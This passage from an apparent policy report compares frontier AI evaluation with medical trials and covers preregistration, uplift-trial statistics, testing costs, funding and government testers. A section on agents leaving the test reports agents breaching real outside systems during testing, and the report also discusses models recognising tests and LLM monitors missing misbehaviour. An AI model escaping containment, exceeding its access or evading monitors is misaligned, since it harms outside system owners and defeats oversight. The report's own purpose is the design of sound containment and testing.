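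Evaluators have secrets too, such as private test sets that lose their value once a developer has seen them. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore treat protecting both sides as one problem. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical safeguards that would protect both evaluators and model data during remote evaluations.

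Evaluators can often avoid the conflict by publishing a conclusion without the confidential evidence, much as financial auditors do. Apollo Research proposes this for training runs. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share. The Hugging Face investigators' experience gives reason for caution about such summaries. They found serious errors in AI-written analysis even though they could examine some of the underlying material themselves.

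When a conclusion is published without evidence, readers also have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. The public can't repeat an embedded evaluator's work, and a rival laboratory usually can't either. A standard could require a second team, chosen by somebody other than the developer, to recheck a sample of the same records. If the first team has classified 10,000 monitoring alerts, the second could reclassify 300 chosen at random without seeing the original labels. If the teams disagreed on 10% of the sample, readers would know how much the classification depends on judgement, even if every alert remained secret.

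Researchers without an agreement with the developer can test public models, but they may face legal risks when they look for dangerous behaviour. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a workshop at which many speakers called for "safe harbors", legal and technical protections for such research. Software security already has comparable protections. Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours, provided that researchers follow established practices and the protections leave no gap in liability. Outside researchers see less than embedded evaluators, but there can be many more of them, and no developer has to approve their staff.

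## How close can AI testing come to a medical trial?

Drug companies, like AI developers, run most of the tests on their own products. Regulators and doctors can still rely on the results because a company must commit to a plan before a trial, follow fixed rules during it and open its records afterwards. AI testers could copy many of these rules almost unchanged, but some depend on features of drugs that AI models lack.

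### What the medical rules require

Most rules for drug trials come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and the drug industry agree on common guidelines. National regulators then adopt these guidelines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, issues them as guidance to companies, according to the 2023 draft of ICH's current guideline on running a trial, *Good Clinical Practice (GCP) E6(R3)*.

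Under the ICH E6 Good Clinical Practice guideline, the company writes a protocol in advance, an ethics committee reviews it, and each hospital keeps records that government inspectors can compare with the reported data. The latest version took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. GaBI Online's *ICH adopts Good Clinical Practice Guideline for clinical trials* (2025) reports that a common standard should also help regulators accept data from one another's countries.

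Another guideline, E9, has covered the statistics since 1998. The protocol has to specify a primary outcome, the main result used to judge the drug, and justify the number of patients. E9 treats randomisation and blinding as the most important protections against bias. Randomisation assigns patients to the drug or the control group by chance, so doctors cannot give the drug to the healthiest ones. Blinding keeps both the patients and the people who assess them from knowing who received which treatment. Under a 2019 addendum, E9(R1), companies should define exactly which effect they want to estimate, for instance whether patients who stop taking the drug still count. CONSORT 2025 is a 30-item checklist of what the published report should contain.

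Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless researchers registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, and after approval the company must keep reporting side effects.

| Rule for medical trials | Closest practice in frontier AI testing | Status in AI |
|---|---|---|
| The company registers the protocol publicly before the trial | A few research teams register their plans, but developers rarely do | Partial |
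| The protocol names a primary outcome and a sample size | Developers publish some danger thresholds in advance, but seldom a single deciding result or a power calculation | Partial |
| A control group shows what happens without the drug | Uplift trials have one, and other tests often use an older model for comparison | Present |
| Chance decides who gets the drug | Uplift trials do the same, and benchmarks don't need to, because every model can attempt every task | Present |
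| Patients and assessors don't know who got the drug | Some graders work blind, but models can often recognise a test | Partial |
| Government inspectors can visit the sites | Developers admit a few outside evaluators on agreed terms | Partial |
| Reports follow a common checklist | Several voluntary templates exist, and developers choose whether to use them | Partial |
| A regulator can refuse approval | Developers need no approval to release a model in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU | Absent |
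| The company must report harm after approval | Developers monitor use, mostly under their own rules | Partial |

Even the rules on harm during testing are much weaker for AI than for drugs. The sponsor of an American drug trial has 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, and seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. American agencies have issued ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models, including notifying the government, but Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes all ten as voluntary.

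Monitoring after release matters at least as much for AI as for drugs, because pre-release tests predict behaviour in real use poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses.

### What changed when trials were registered

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin found that registration was strongly associated with results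 showing no effect.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the data, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, nearly as large a share as in the earlier trials.

Registration may not explain the whole drop. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved over the same decades, so a new drug had less to add. Success is also uncommon in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 mega-trials showed a significant advantage for the treatment on the primary outcome, and that mega-trials tended to give less favourable results than the smaller trials before them.

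Registration also achieves little if nobody compares the plan with the report. Ben Goldacre's COMPare project at Oxford made this comparison for 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in late 2015 and early 2016. Only nine had reported their outcomes correctly. The others had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so, although all five journals endorsed CONSORT.

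### Registering an AI test

AI testers have at least as much freedom to choose a convenient result. METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the harness affects safety scores, identifies 29 decisions in its own analysis that could have been made differently. The choice of scoring method alone could create an apparent effect or reverse it. The study registered its plan in advance, a practice it describes as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

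Few drug companies could afford to repeat a trial 20 times, but an AI laboratory can rerun a short benchmark in an afternoon. *Preregister Experiments with AI Agents*, a set of conference slides about experiments that use agents in place of human participants, warns that cheap experiments and flexible analysis make it easy to keep searching for a wanted result. If a tester runs 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

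*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations. Two of the ten researchers work at the EU's AI Office. The paper points out that recent system cards from the largest developers give very little information about why the developer chose certain benchmarks or whether it ran others and left them out. A registered plan would let readers spot a missing test.

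The project's web page, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, sets out six phases. The tester defines the goals, designs the evaluation, writes a project plan, collects the data, analyses them and reviews the result. Before the main data collection, the tester submits the plan to a repository that records the date. The plan states what is being tested, which methods the tester chose and why, and how the data will be analysed. The tester may still change the plan if a pilot run reveals a fault, but the final report must list and explain every deviation.

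Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six examples, including a search for prompts that make GPT-3 produce false statements and a choice between two face-recognition systems. None tests a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and the proposal is mainly for small and medium-sized teams. The protocol would also need someone with the authority to demand a plan. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, includes an item on whether a public plan existed before the developers built the evaluation, so readers could at least see when there was none.

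A tester cannot register the best prompts and tools for elicitation before experimenting to find them. Drug companies have a similar problem with doses, so they look for a suitable dose in smaller, exploratory trials and then fix it for the large trial that decides approval. AI testers could experiment freely on development tasks, register the harness and budget that worked best, and run the final tasks once under those conditions. The NAAIMES guide already puts protocol design and elicitation experiments in the same step, so a tester who follows it would only have to add the registration.

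Researchers can even register a test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 it registered the datasets, the configurations, the rules for excluding results and the criteria for including future models. It then ran the fixed protocol on the six eligible models that came out afterwards. A developer could likewise register its tests for dangerous capabilities before training ends, when it has no scores that might tempt it to change them.

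Publishing a test plan could reveal secret tasks. A tester can avoid this by publishing only a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the plan, and showing the plan itself to an auditor later. *PRML tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding page, describes one such project, which aims to let a third party verify that the criteria came before the results. But a developer could file ten secret plans and reveal only the one its model passed. The registry would therefore have to publish how many plans each developer had filed and require a result for every one.

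### A trial with 153 novices

Uplift trials come closest to medical practice because they test people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest so far in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no human guidance. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

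The team followed the medical rules closely. It registered the trial before the participants started and the statistical plan before anyone analysing the data knew which group was which. An independent statistician assigned the groups using random numbers published by a public NIST service at a time registered beforehand, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient result. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed those from different groups together before the assessors saw them. But the participants knew whether they had AI help, as they would in almost any uplift trial.

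The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was therefore 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are compatible with the AI models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

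Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier. A statistical model combining all the tasks estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI help, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the primary outcome.

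The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Measuring steps gives a small trial more information, but it can also mislead, as intermediate outcomes such as blood pressure can in medicine. Around 1990, a large American trial found that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths. In Hong's trial, the AI group did worse on only one step, completing the cloning task. The models had helped people get further, but often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents.

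The team also changed the trial while it was running, and reported the changes. After the last session, it lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of the original. The people who made this decision did not know who was in which group, so they could not have picked a threshold to favour one group.

The AI group also gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 when they were released partway through the trial. Such a change would be very unusual in a drug trial. It made the trial more realistic, since real users would also have switched, but the result does not describe any single model, so a developer could not cite it as a pre-deployment test of GPT-5.

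### How many people an uplift trial needs

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

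The formula for comparing two models on separate sets of tasks also works for two groups of people. If AI help doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the variances of the two groups would be 0.062 and 0.115. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.062 + 0.115)/0.066², or about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. At 156 hours per person, the participants would spend about 100,000 hours in the laboratory, compared with 24,000 in the original design.

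Even the difference in cell culture, from 55.3% to 68.8%, would take about 200 people per group to detect reliably. The original team used one-sided tests, which look only for an increase and need fewer people. They make sense when the concern is whether AI makes people more dangerous. Under E9, a stricter threshold is preferable for these tests, so that companies do not get an easier test by choosing one side.

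A developer that wants to release a model must instead show that the model adds little, and failing to find a significant difference does not show this. Medicine uses non-inferiority trials for this purpose. The company names in advance the largest acceptable disadvantage and has to rule out anything worse. An AI developer could likewise commit in advance to ruling out a rise of 6.6 percentage points or more. If the model added nothing and 6.6% of people succeeded in both groups, the developer would need about 220 people in each.

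However, carelessness makes a favourable result more likely in a non-inferiority trial. When patients forget their pills, two drugs look more alike than they are. Similarly, a dangerous model can look safe because novices use it badly. In Hong's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and everyone had only four hours of training in using AI. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk.

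Dropouts cause a similar problem. The main analysis kept the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions in their original groups. Drug regulators prefer this because it stops a company from excluding patients who did badly. But it also tends to shrink the difference between groups, which is cautious when the claim is that a drug works but not when the claim is that a model is harmless. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was 17 points, compared with 13.5 in the main analysis.

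E9(R1) offers a way to deal with this by requiring the tester to state beforehand whose uplift the trial should measure. The effect of eight weeks' access on an average novice is a different quantity from the effect on a motivated novice who has learned to use the models well. A regulator worried about terrorism would care more about the motivated novice, and could require better training and count attendance differently.

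NIST has started to write guidance for such trials. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for comment until 22 February. CAISI issued the draft under its new name, CAISSI. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that CAISI's earlier draft dealt with automated benchmarks, which suit evaluations with people less well. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) also includes uplift studies, and borrows methods from psychology, economics and biology.

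A well-run trial will not settle how much uplift is too much. Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on what counts as meaningful uplift for a novice. Without an agreed threshold, a developer cannot calculate how many participants a trial needs, and a regulator cannot say whether the result rules out meaningful uplift.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The pill sold in a pharmacy contains the same molecule that was tested in the trial, but an AI developer may change the model, its filters and its tools within weeks of release. Each change can make the earlier test evidence less relevant.

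People also do not usually try to make drugs harmful. The nearest medical case is opioid painkillers, which some users crush or dissolve to get the whole dose at once. In 2015 the FDA advised manufacturers of pills meant to resist this to try to defeat their own product in the laboratory, have experienced drug users rate its appeal, and study abuse after approval. These studies resemble safeguard tests for AI. After the maker of OxyContin made its pills harder to crush in 2010, many users switched to heroin. Likewise, showing that one AI model resists misuse does not show whether attackers will move to another.

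The FDA also approves a drug for a particular use, defined by the condition, dose and group of patients, and the trial can recruit from that group. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, so there is no equivalent population to sample. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's government, asks testers to describe the context of their measurements well enough for readers to judge how far the results generalise. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST is drafting a method for organisations to build their own tests instead of relying on one test for everybody. A hospital could use the method to test a model on its own patients' questions, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model before it knows who the customers are.

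A reader commenting on the essay *We need a science of evals* pointed to a deeper difference. Aircraft engineers have to show that a plane can fly a certain distance safely, not find the greatest distance it could ever fly. Drug trials are similar, since the company mainly has to show that the drug works at the approved dose. Tests of dangerous capabilities, however, look for the most a model could do under any conditions, and no number of failed attempts can establish that limit.

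### Where AI testers have it easier

In other respects, AI testers can do things that medical researchers cannot. A patient cannot both take a drug and not take it at the same time, so researchers need two groups, with enough patients for their differences to average out. A tester can give identical copies of a model the same task with and without a tool, a safeguard or a change in wording. This removes the differences between individuals that medical trials need so many patients to average out, although the tester still has to run each version several times.

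A tester can also keep a complete record of what an agent wrote and did. If the grader turns out to be faulty, the tester can grade the old runs again, whereas a medical researcher who forgot to measure blood pressure during a trial cannot go back and measure it.

Medical trials take months or years and may harm patients, so researchers plan for the smallest number of patients needed to answer the question. AI testers mostly risk money and computing time, though the breach of Hugging Face's systems showed that a badly contained test can harm outsiders. Unless a single run is very expensive, testers have little excuse for using too small a sample or not repeating an important result.

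These advantages largely disappear in uplift trials, because researchers cannot copy the novices. A developer could run cheap automated tests on every version of a model and use occasional uplift trials to check whether the automated scores predict what people can do with it. Medical researchers similarly check whether intermediate measures such as blood pressure predict strokes and deaths. Each uplift trial provides only one comparison, so the developer would need several, with models of different ability, to show how automated scores relate to trial results.

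### An FDA for AI

Some people want AI to adopt medicine's style of regulator as well as its testing methods. The American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in a 2017 article. In 2023, Sam Altman proposed to a US Senate committee an agency that would license the most capable models and withdraw licences from developers that broke its safety rules. That year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Safe before sale*, which drew on the FDA to recommend approval gates where developers would have to prove that their models were safe.

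The main advantage of an agency would be to reverse the burden of proof. A developer can now release a model after an inconclusive test, whereas a drug company usually has to run another trial after an inconclusive one. An agency could also compare competing companies' unpublished results and notice when one had left out a test.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing would be neither feasible nor effective. In their view, cheaper training lets more people build capable models outside the licensing system, while the cost of a licence protects the few companies that already have one. Economists have long made a related complaint about the FDA. In 1973, Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without improving their average quality. Other economists have disputed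 his figures, but an agency does have an incentive to be overcautious, because the public notices a harmful approval much more readily than a useful product that arrived late.

Small tests would make this problem worse. If a test had only 200 tasks, a rule that required evidence of safety would hold back many models whose true scores were low enough to pass. Larger tests would reduce these mistakes, but not the uncertainty about whether the tasks represent the danger. CAISI says in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

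The FDA started with less demanding rules than it has today. Under a 1938 law, drug companies had to submit evidence of safety, and a drug could normally go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. They did not have to prove effectiveness until 1962. An AI agency could start the same way, with the power to object to releases that had clearly inadequate tests, and demand more as testing methods improved. An automatic deadline would limit delays, but an agency with too few experts might let dangerous models through because it ran out of time.

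The FDA also has a partial answer to the problem of products that change. Since 2022, the law has allowed the maker of an AI medical device to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised it, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Similarly, regulators accept new strains in flu vaccines each year without asking for another full trial of effectiveness.

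Planning changes in advance works best when the product keeps the same purpose. The maker of software that detects an irregular heartbeat can promise to retrain it on more patients and release the new version only if it still finds a stated share of cases. An AI developer could make a similar promise about a compressed version of a released model, specifying which tests it would rerun and how much each score could change. It could not write such a plan for a new generation of models, because it does not know in advance which abilities training will produce. A new tool, such as one that lets a chatbot run code, would also need a new review if it gave the model access to systems the original tests left out.

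## Can testing keep pace with new models, and at what cost?

Repeated runs, a second harness and checks for test awareness make an evaluation more reliable, but they take time and money. Meanwhile, developers release new models every few weeks.

### How often new models appear

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, no model since has led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

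These figures leave out models that never took the lead. Epoch AI's data include at least 15 models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released between early February and early June 2026. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came out at intervals of eight, four and seven weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8.

One model can also need several tests. Epoch AI lists five reasoning settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and four for GPT-5.2, and gives all of a model's settings the same index value. A safety tester can't assume the settings are equivalent. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting.

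Outside testers have had from less than a week to more than 20 business days with a model before its release. Testing all 15 models for 20 business days each would have taken 60 weeks of work in a period of about 18 weeks, so an organisation that tested them all would have needed four teams. Small models such as GPT-5.4 nano hardly need such a long test, but the larger ones alone would still have required more than one team.

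Some tests take longer than the testing period. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark developed with METR in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch and may work for weeks at a time. With more computers, a tester can run many attempts at once, but each attempt still takes as long. The uplift trial with 153 novices took about eight weeks. A tester could start these tests on an early checkpoint, then use shorter ones to check whether the finished model is more capable.

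### What the runs cost

The computing cost of testing one model in one risk area, such as hacking, is

cost = tasks × runs × cost per run × harnesses × versions

Suppose a tester runs 200 tasks ten times each on every combination of three harnesses and six versions of a model. A version can be a checkpoint, a reasoning setting or a copy without safeguards. At $20 per run, the 36,000 runs would cost $720,000. Testing four risk areas this way would cost about $2.9 million.

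The $20 figure is invented, and published costs vary widely. UK AISI's hacking tasks cost about $10 per attempt on average and less than $60 at most. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, cite a cost of about $3,000 per task when OpenAI ran its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

| Cost per run | Cost of 36,000 runs |
|---|---|
| $10 (UK AISI's average) | $360,000 |
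| $20 (invented case) | $720,000 |
| $60 (UK AISI's upper limit) | $2.2 million |
| $3,000 (o3 on ARC-AGI) | $108 million |

Testing a model with several harnesses and reasoning settings quickly gets expensive. ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses and six reasoning settings, cost about $357,000 for a single benchmark, and turning down the reasoning didn't save money.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how such costs change over time by multiplying the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks by token prices at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. But the price of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. If that rise continued, running the $720,000 evaluation on the leading models a year later would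 cost between $2.2 million and $13 million. The rise may have been unusually steep because reasoning models arrived during this period.

Testers have to use the newest model, so they pay the rising price, while attackers who need only last year's level of ability pay the falling one. An attack that was too expensive to be a concern during testing may therefore become affordable soon afterwards.

A standard could control costs by setting a fixed dollar budget, but this would make new models look weaker than they are. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on the GPQA-Diamond science questions improved only about half as fast at a constant cost.

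A better way to save money would be to test fewer combinations in full. The invented case has 18 pairs of harness and version. The tester could run two of them in full and give the other 16 only 50 tasks with two runs each, which takes 5,600 runs and costs $112,000. However, if the results correlate as in the earlier example of paired comparisons, a short test would reliably detect only a difference of about 17 points or more from a full one. That would be enough to notice a gap as large as Astra's between harnesses, and the tester could then run that combination in full.

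### What computing power cannot replace

Good tasks still depend on people. METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Three successful attempts at each of the other 26 would take at least 624 hours of skilled work, about a quarter of the time spent on all the human attempts behind the first version of the time horizon. Failed attempts, which METR doesn't count, would add to that total.

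At $100 an hour, 624 hours would cost about $62,000, much less than the cost of computing in the invented case. It is harder to find people who have the right skills and can spend several days on one task. If models progress to tasks that take a person a month, timing each human attempt will take a month. But testers can record how long people take before a new model arrives and reuse those times for every later model, so laboratories could share them. A standard could encourage sharing by specifying how to record the times and the workers' experience.

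Tests for biological and chemical dangers also need laboratories, and some need staff with security clearance and computers approved for classified material. A tester can rent more processors within a day, but can't set up a secure laboratory or clear new staff in the ten business days before a launch.

### The government testers

The American government spends little on this work. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan, and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. It also has more than three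 times CAISI's staff.

If CAISI spent its whole $10 million on computing, it could run the full invented evaluation, which covers four risk areas, on three models. With the cheaper design, it could test all 15 models from early 2026 for $6.7 million, leaving only $3.3 million for salaries and everything else. But developers may supply the computing for free, as they do for METR. One bill in Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, and a draft of another would authorise $100 million.

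CAISI has also lost much of its public role. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. CAISI continued to test models internally, according to the article, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In August, members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped.

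By November, CAISI had no permanent leader, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the resulting concerns about the centre's independence. Some people see an advantage in the arrangement because closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

CAISI still publishes guidance on methods, such as its November draft on uplift trials. But a laboratory that follows this guidance can't compare its results with assessments that CAISI keeps secret. Transformer notes that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that nobody disclosed, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

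New York State launched its own testing programme in November 2026, with more than 80 scientists and access to a $500 million computing partnership. However, Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the scientists can study only what companies disclose publicly, so the programme will not help with pre-release testing.

### Small evaluators with many new clients

The independent evaluators are small, but their funding is growing quickly. CNBC (2026) reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In August, METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million.

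Demand is growing too. The companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), a Czech news report from December. METR's *Featured Research* lists six reviews and investigations with companies in the ten months to late August 2026. Even with much more money, METR would have to train new staff before it could do many more of these at once, and a standard that suddenly required them for every release would probably lower their quality.

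### Who should pay

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the evaluator, as Anthropic is paying Accenture to test its safeguards. But an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid an unfavourable report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC article whether such an evaluator's business would "dry up". Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent.

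Donations avoid this conflict. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it uses large amounts of free tokens from the companies, and a developer that supplies the tokens could limit how many runs an evaluator makes. Donors may also prefer to fund research on dramatic risks rather than routine tests of every release.

Governments can pay evaluators with tax money, as the European AI Office does under a small contract with METR. This makes evaluators dependent on politics instead of on developers. Governments can also have reasons to keep results private, including legitimate concerns about national security, as CAISI's halt in publication shows.

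A pooled fund could let developers pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Developers could pay into such a fund according to how many frontier models they release, and the fund would assign an evaluator to each model. In the invented example, the full evaluation of 15 models would cost about $43 million, which companies that have raised tens of billions can afford. The largest developers would still try to influence the body, so they should not control its board or be able to withhold their contributions after a bad report.

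A pooled fund seems the best of these options for routine tests, because the developer cannot choose a more lenient evaluator. Until such a fund exists, direct payment is acceptable if the contract fixes the fee in advance and the report discloses it.

### When agents leave the test

Testing can cause harm. In 2026, AI agents being tested reached real outside systems, most prominently in the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic temporarily suspended external cyber evaluations.

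Tests of dangerous capabilities deliberately create some of the conditions for such accidents. The tester removes the model's safeguards, gives it hacking tools and a large budget, and tells it to break into something. Even a rare failure becomes likely over many runs. If a model escaped in one run in 10,000, the chance of at least one escape in 36,000 runs would be about 97%.

Testers can't show through trials alone that the escape rate is low enough. Even if one model completes 30,000 runs without escaping, a more capable model could find a way out that the first one missed. Containment therefore needs several barriers, each of which would hold if another failed.

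Network isolation is the most important barrier. A standard should require test machines to have no internet connection by default, with local copies of any websites or software the task needs. If a task requires a live connection, the tester should allow only named services and record all traffic. The tester also has to check what an agent could do through each approved service, because it can pass messages on to other services.

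The targets should be machines that the tester owns, with invented company names and internet addresses that cannot lead to anyone else. The agent should never receive real passwords or access keys. These rules limit the damage if someone connects the network incorrectly, because the agent would have neither instructions that point to a real organisation nor the credentials to get into one.

Before a model is tested, someone other than the engineer who built the test environment should try to escape from it. During the test, a monitoring system outside the agent's reach should be able to cut the connection and stop all the runs at once. Unless the test is about cooperation, running agents in separate environments would stop one agent from sharing an escape route with the rest.

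After an escape, the tester should preserve the records, warn the owners of any affected systems, and suspend similar tests until someone has found the cause. The standard also has to cover the model's release in the meantime. If a developer could release the model while the tests were suspended, it could avoid the rest of the evaluation.

Good containment makes some results more reliable, because an agent without internet access can't look up the answers. But a sealed network with invented companies looks artificial, so a model may more easily recognise that it is being tested. Safety should take priority in tests of hacking ability, and the tester can separately measure how recognising the test affects the results. Tests of everyday behaviour don't need hacking tools and can use more realistic surroundings.

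### How far automation helps

Software already runs most agent tests and scores many of them. But an automatic check of the final result can miss problems in how the agent reached it. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that an agent may appear to have booked a flight correctly even though it made a serious mistake in one of the steps.

People can't read the record of every run in a large test. At 20 minutes each, 36,000 records would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. If a language model flagged 2% of the runs as suspicious, people could review those 720 in 240 hours and a random 300 of the others in another 100, which would take ten reviewers about a week. If they found no problems in the 300, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged runs, or about 350, had problems.

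Testers would have to repeat this human check for each new model, because it might misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't recognise. They should also avoid relying only on a monitor from the company whose model they are testing, since the monitor and the tested model may share weaknesses.

AI can also find faults in the tasks, as it did in the audit of FrontierMath. So far it has been much less useful for deciding what to test, judging by the evaluations that models designed for METR. Automation can therefore make an existing test cheaper and faster, but experts still have to recognise when a new kind of model needs a different test.

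### Academic tests of older models

University researchers could share the work, but they often test models that are well behind the best ones. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. The median gap between the models tested and the best one publicly available at the time of the test was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it grew by about 4 points per year.

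For comparison, OpenAI's leading models gained 11.3 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The median gap therefore equals about eight months of progress. Part of the gap comes from researchers choosing cheaper models, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't state when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or less than three months of progress. The gap may be smaller in these papers because the researchers were more careful, or the estimated dates may exaggerate it in the others.

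Many papers also describe their results too broadly. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on. A reader may conclude that AI can't do something when the researchers tested only a small model without tools. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun the tests with better models, so their study doesn't show whether the conclusions would change.

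It proposes a 13-item checklist for reporting the model and its settings, which journals would enforce, and asks research funders to pay for access to models. The checklist would make old results easier to interpret, but only access to models would make the tests more current. Developers could give a few university groups the same early access as other outside testers if the groups follow the same containment rules.

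## Which standards exist, and could they be made binding?

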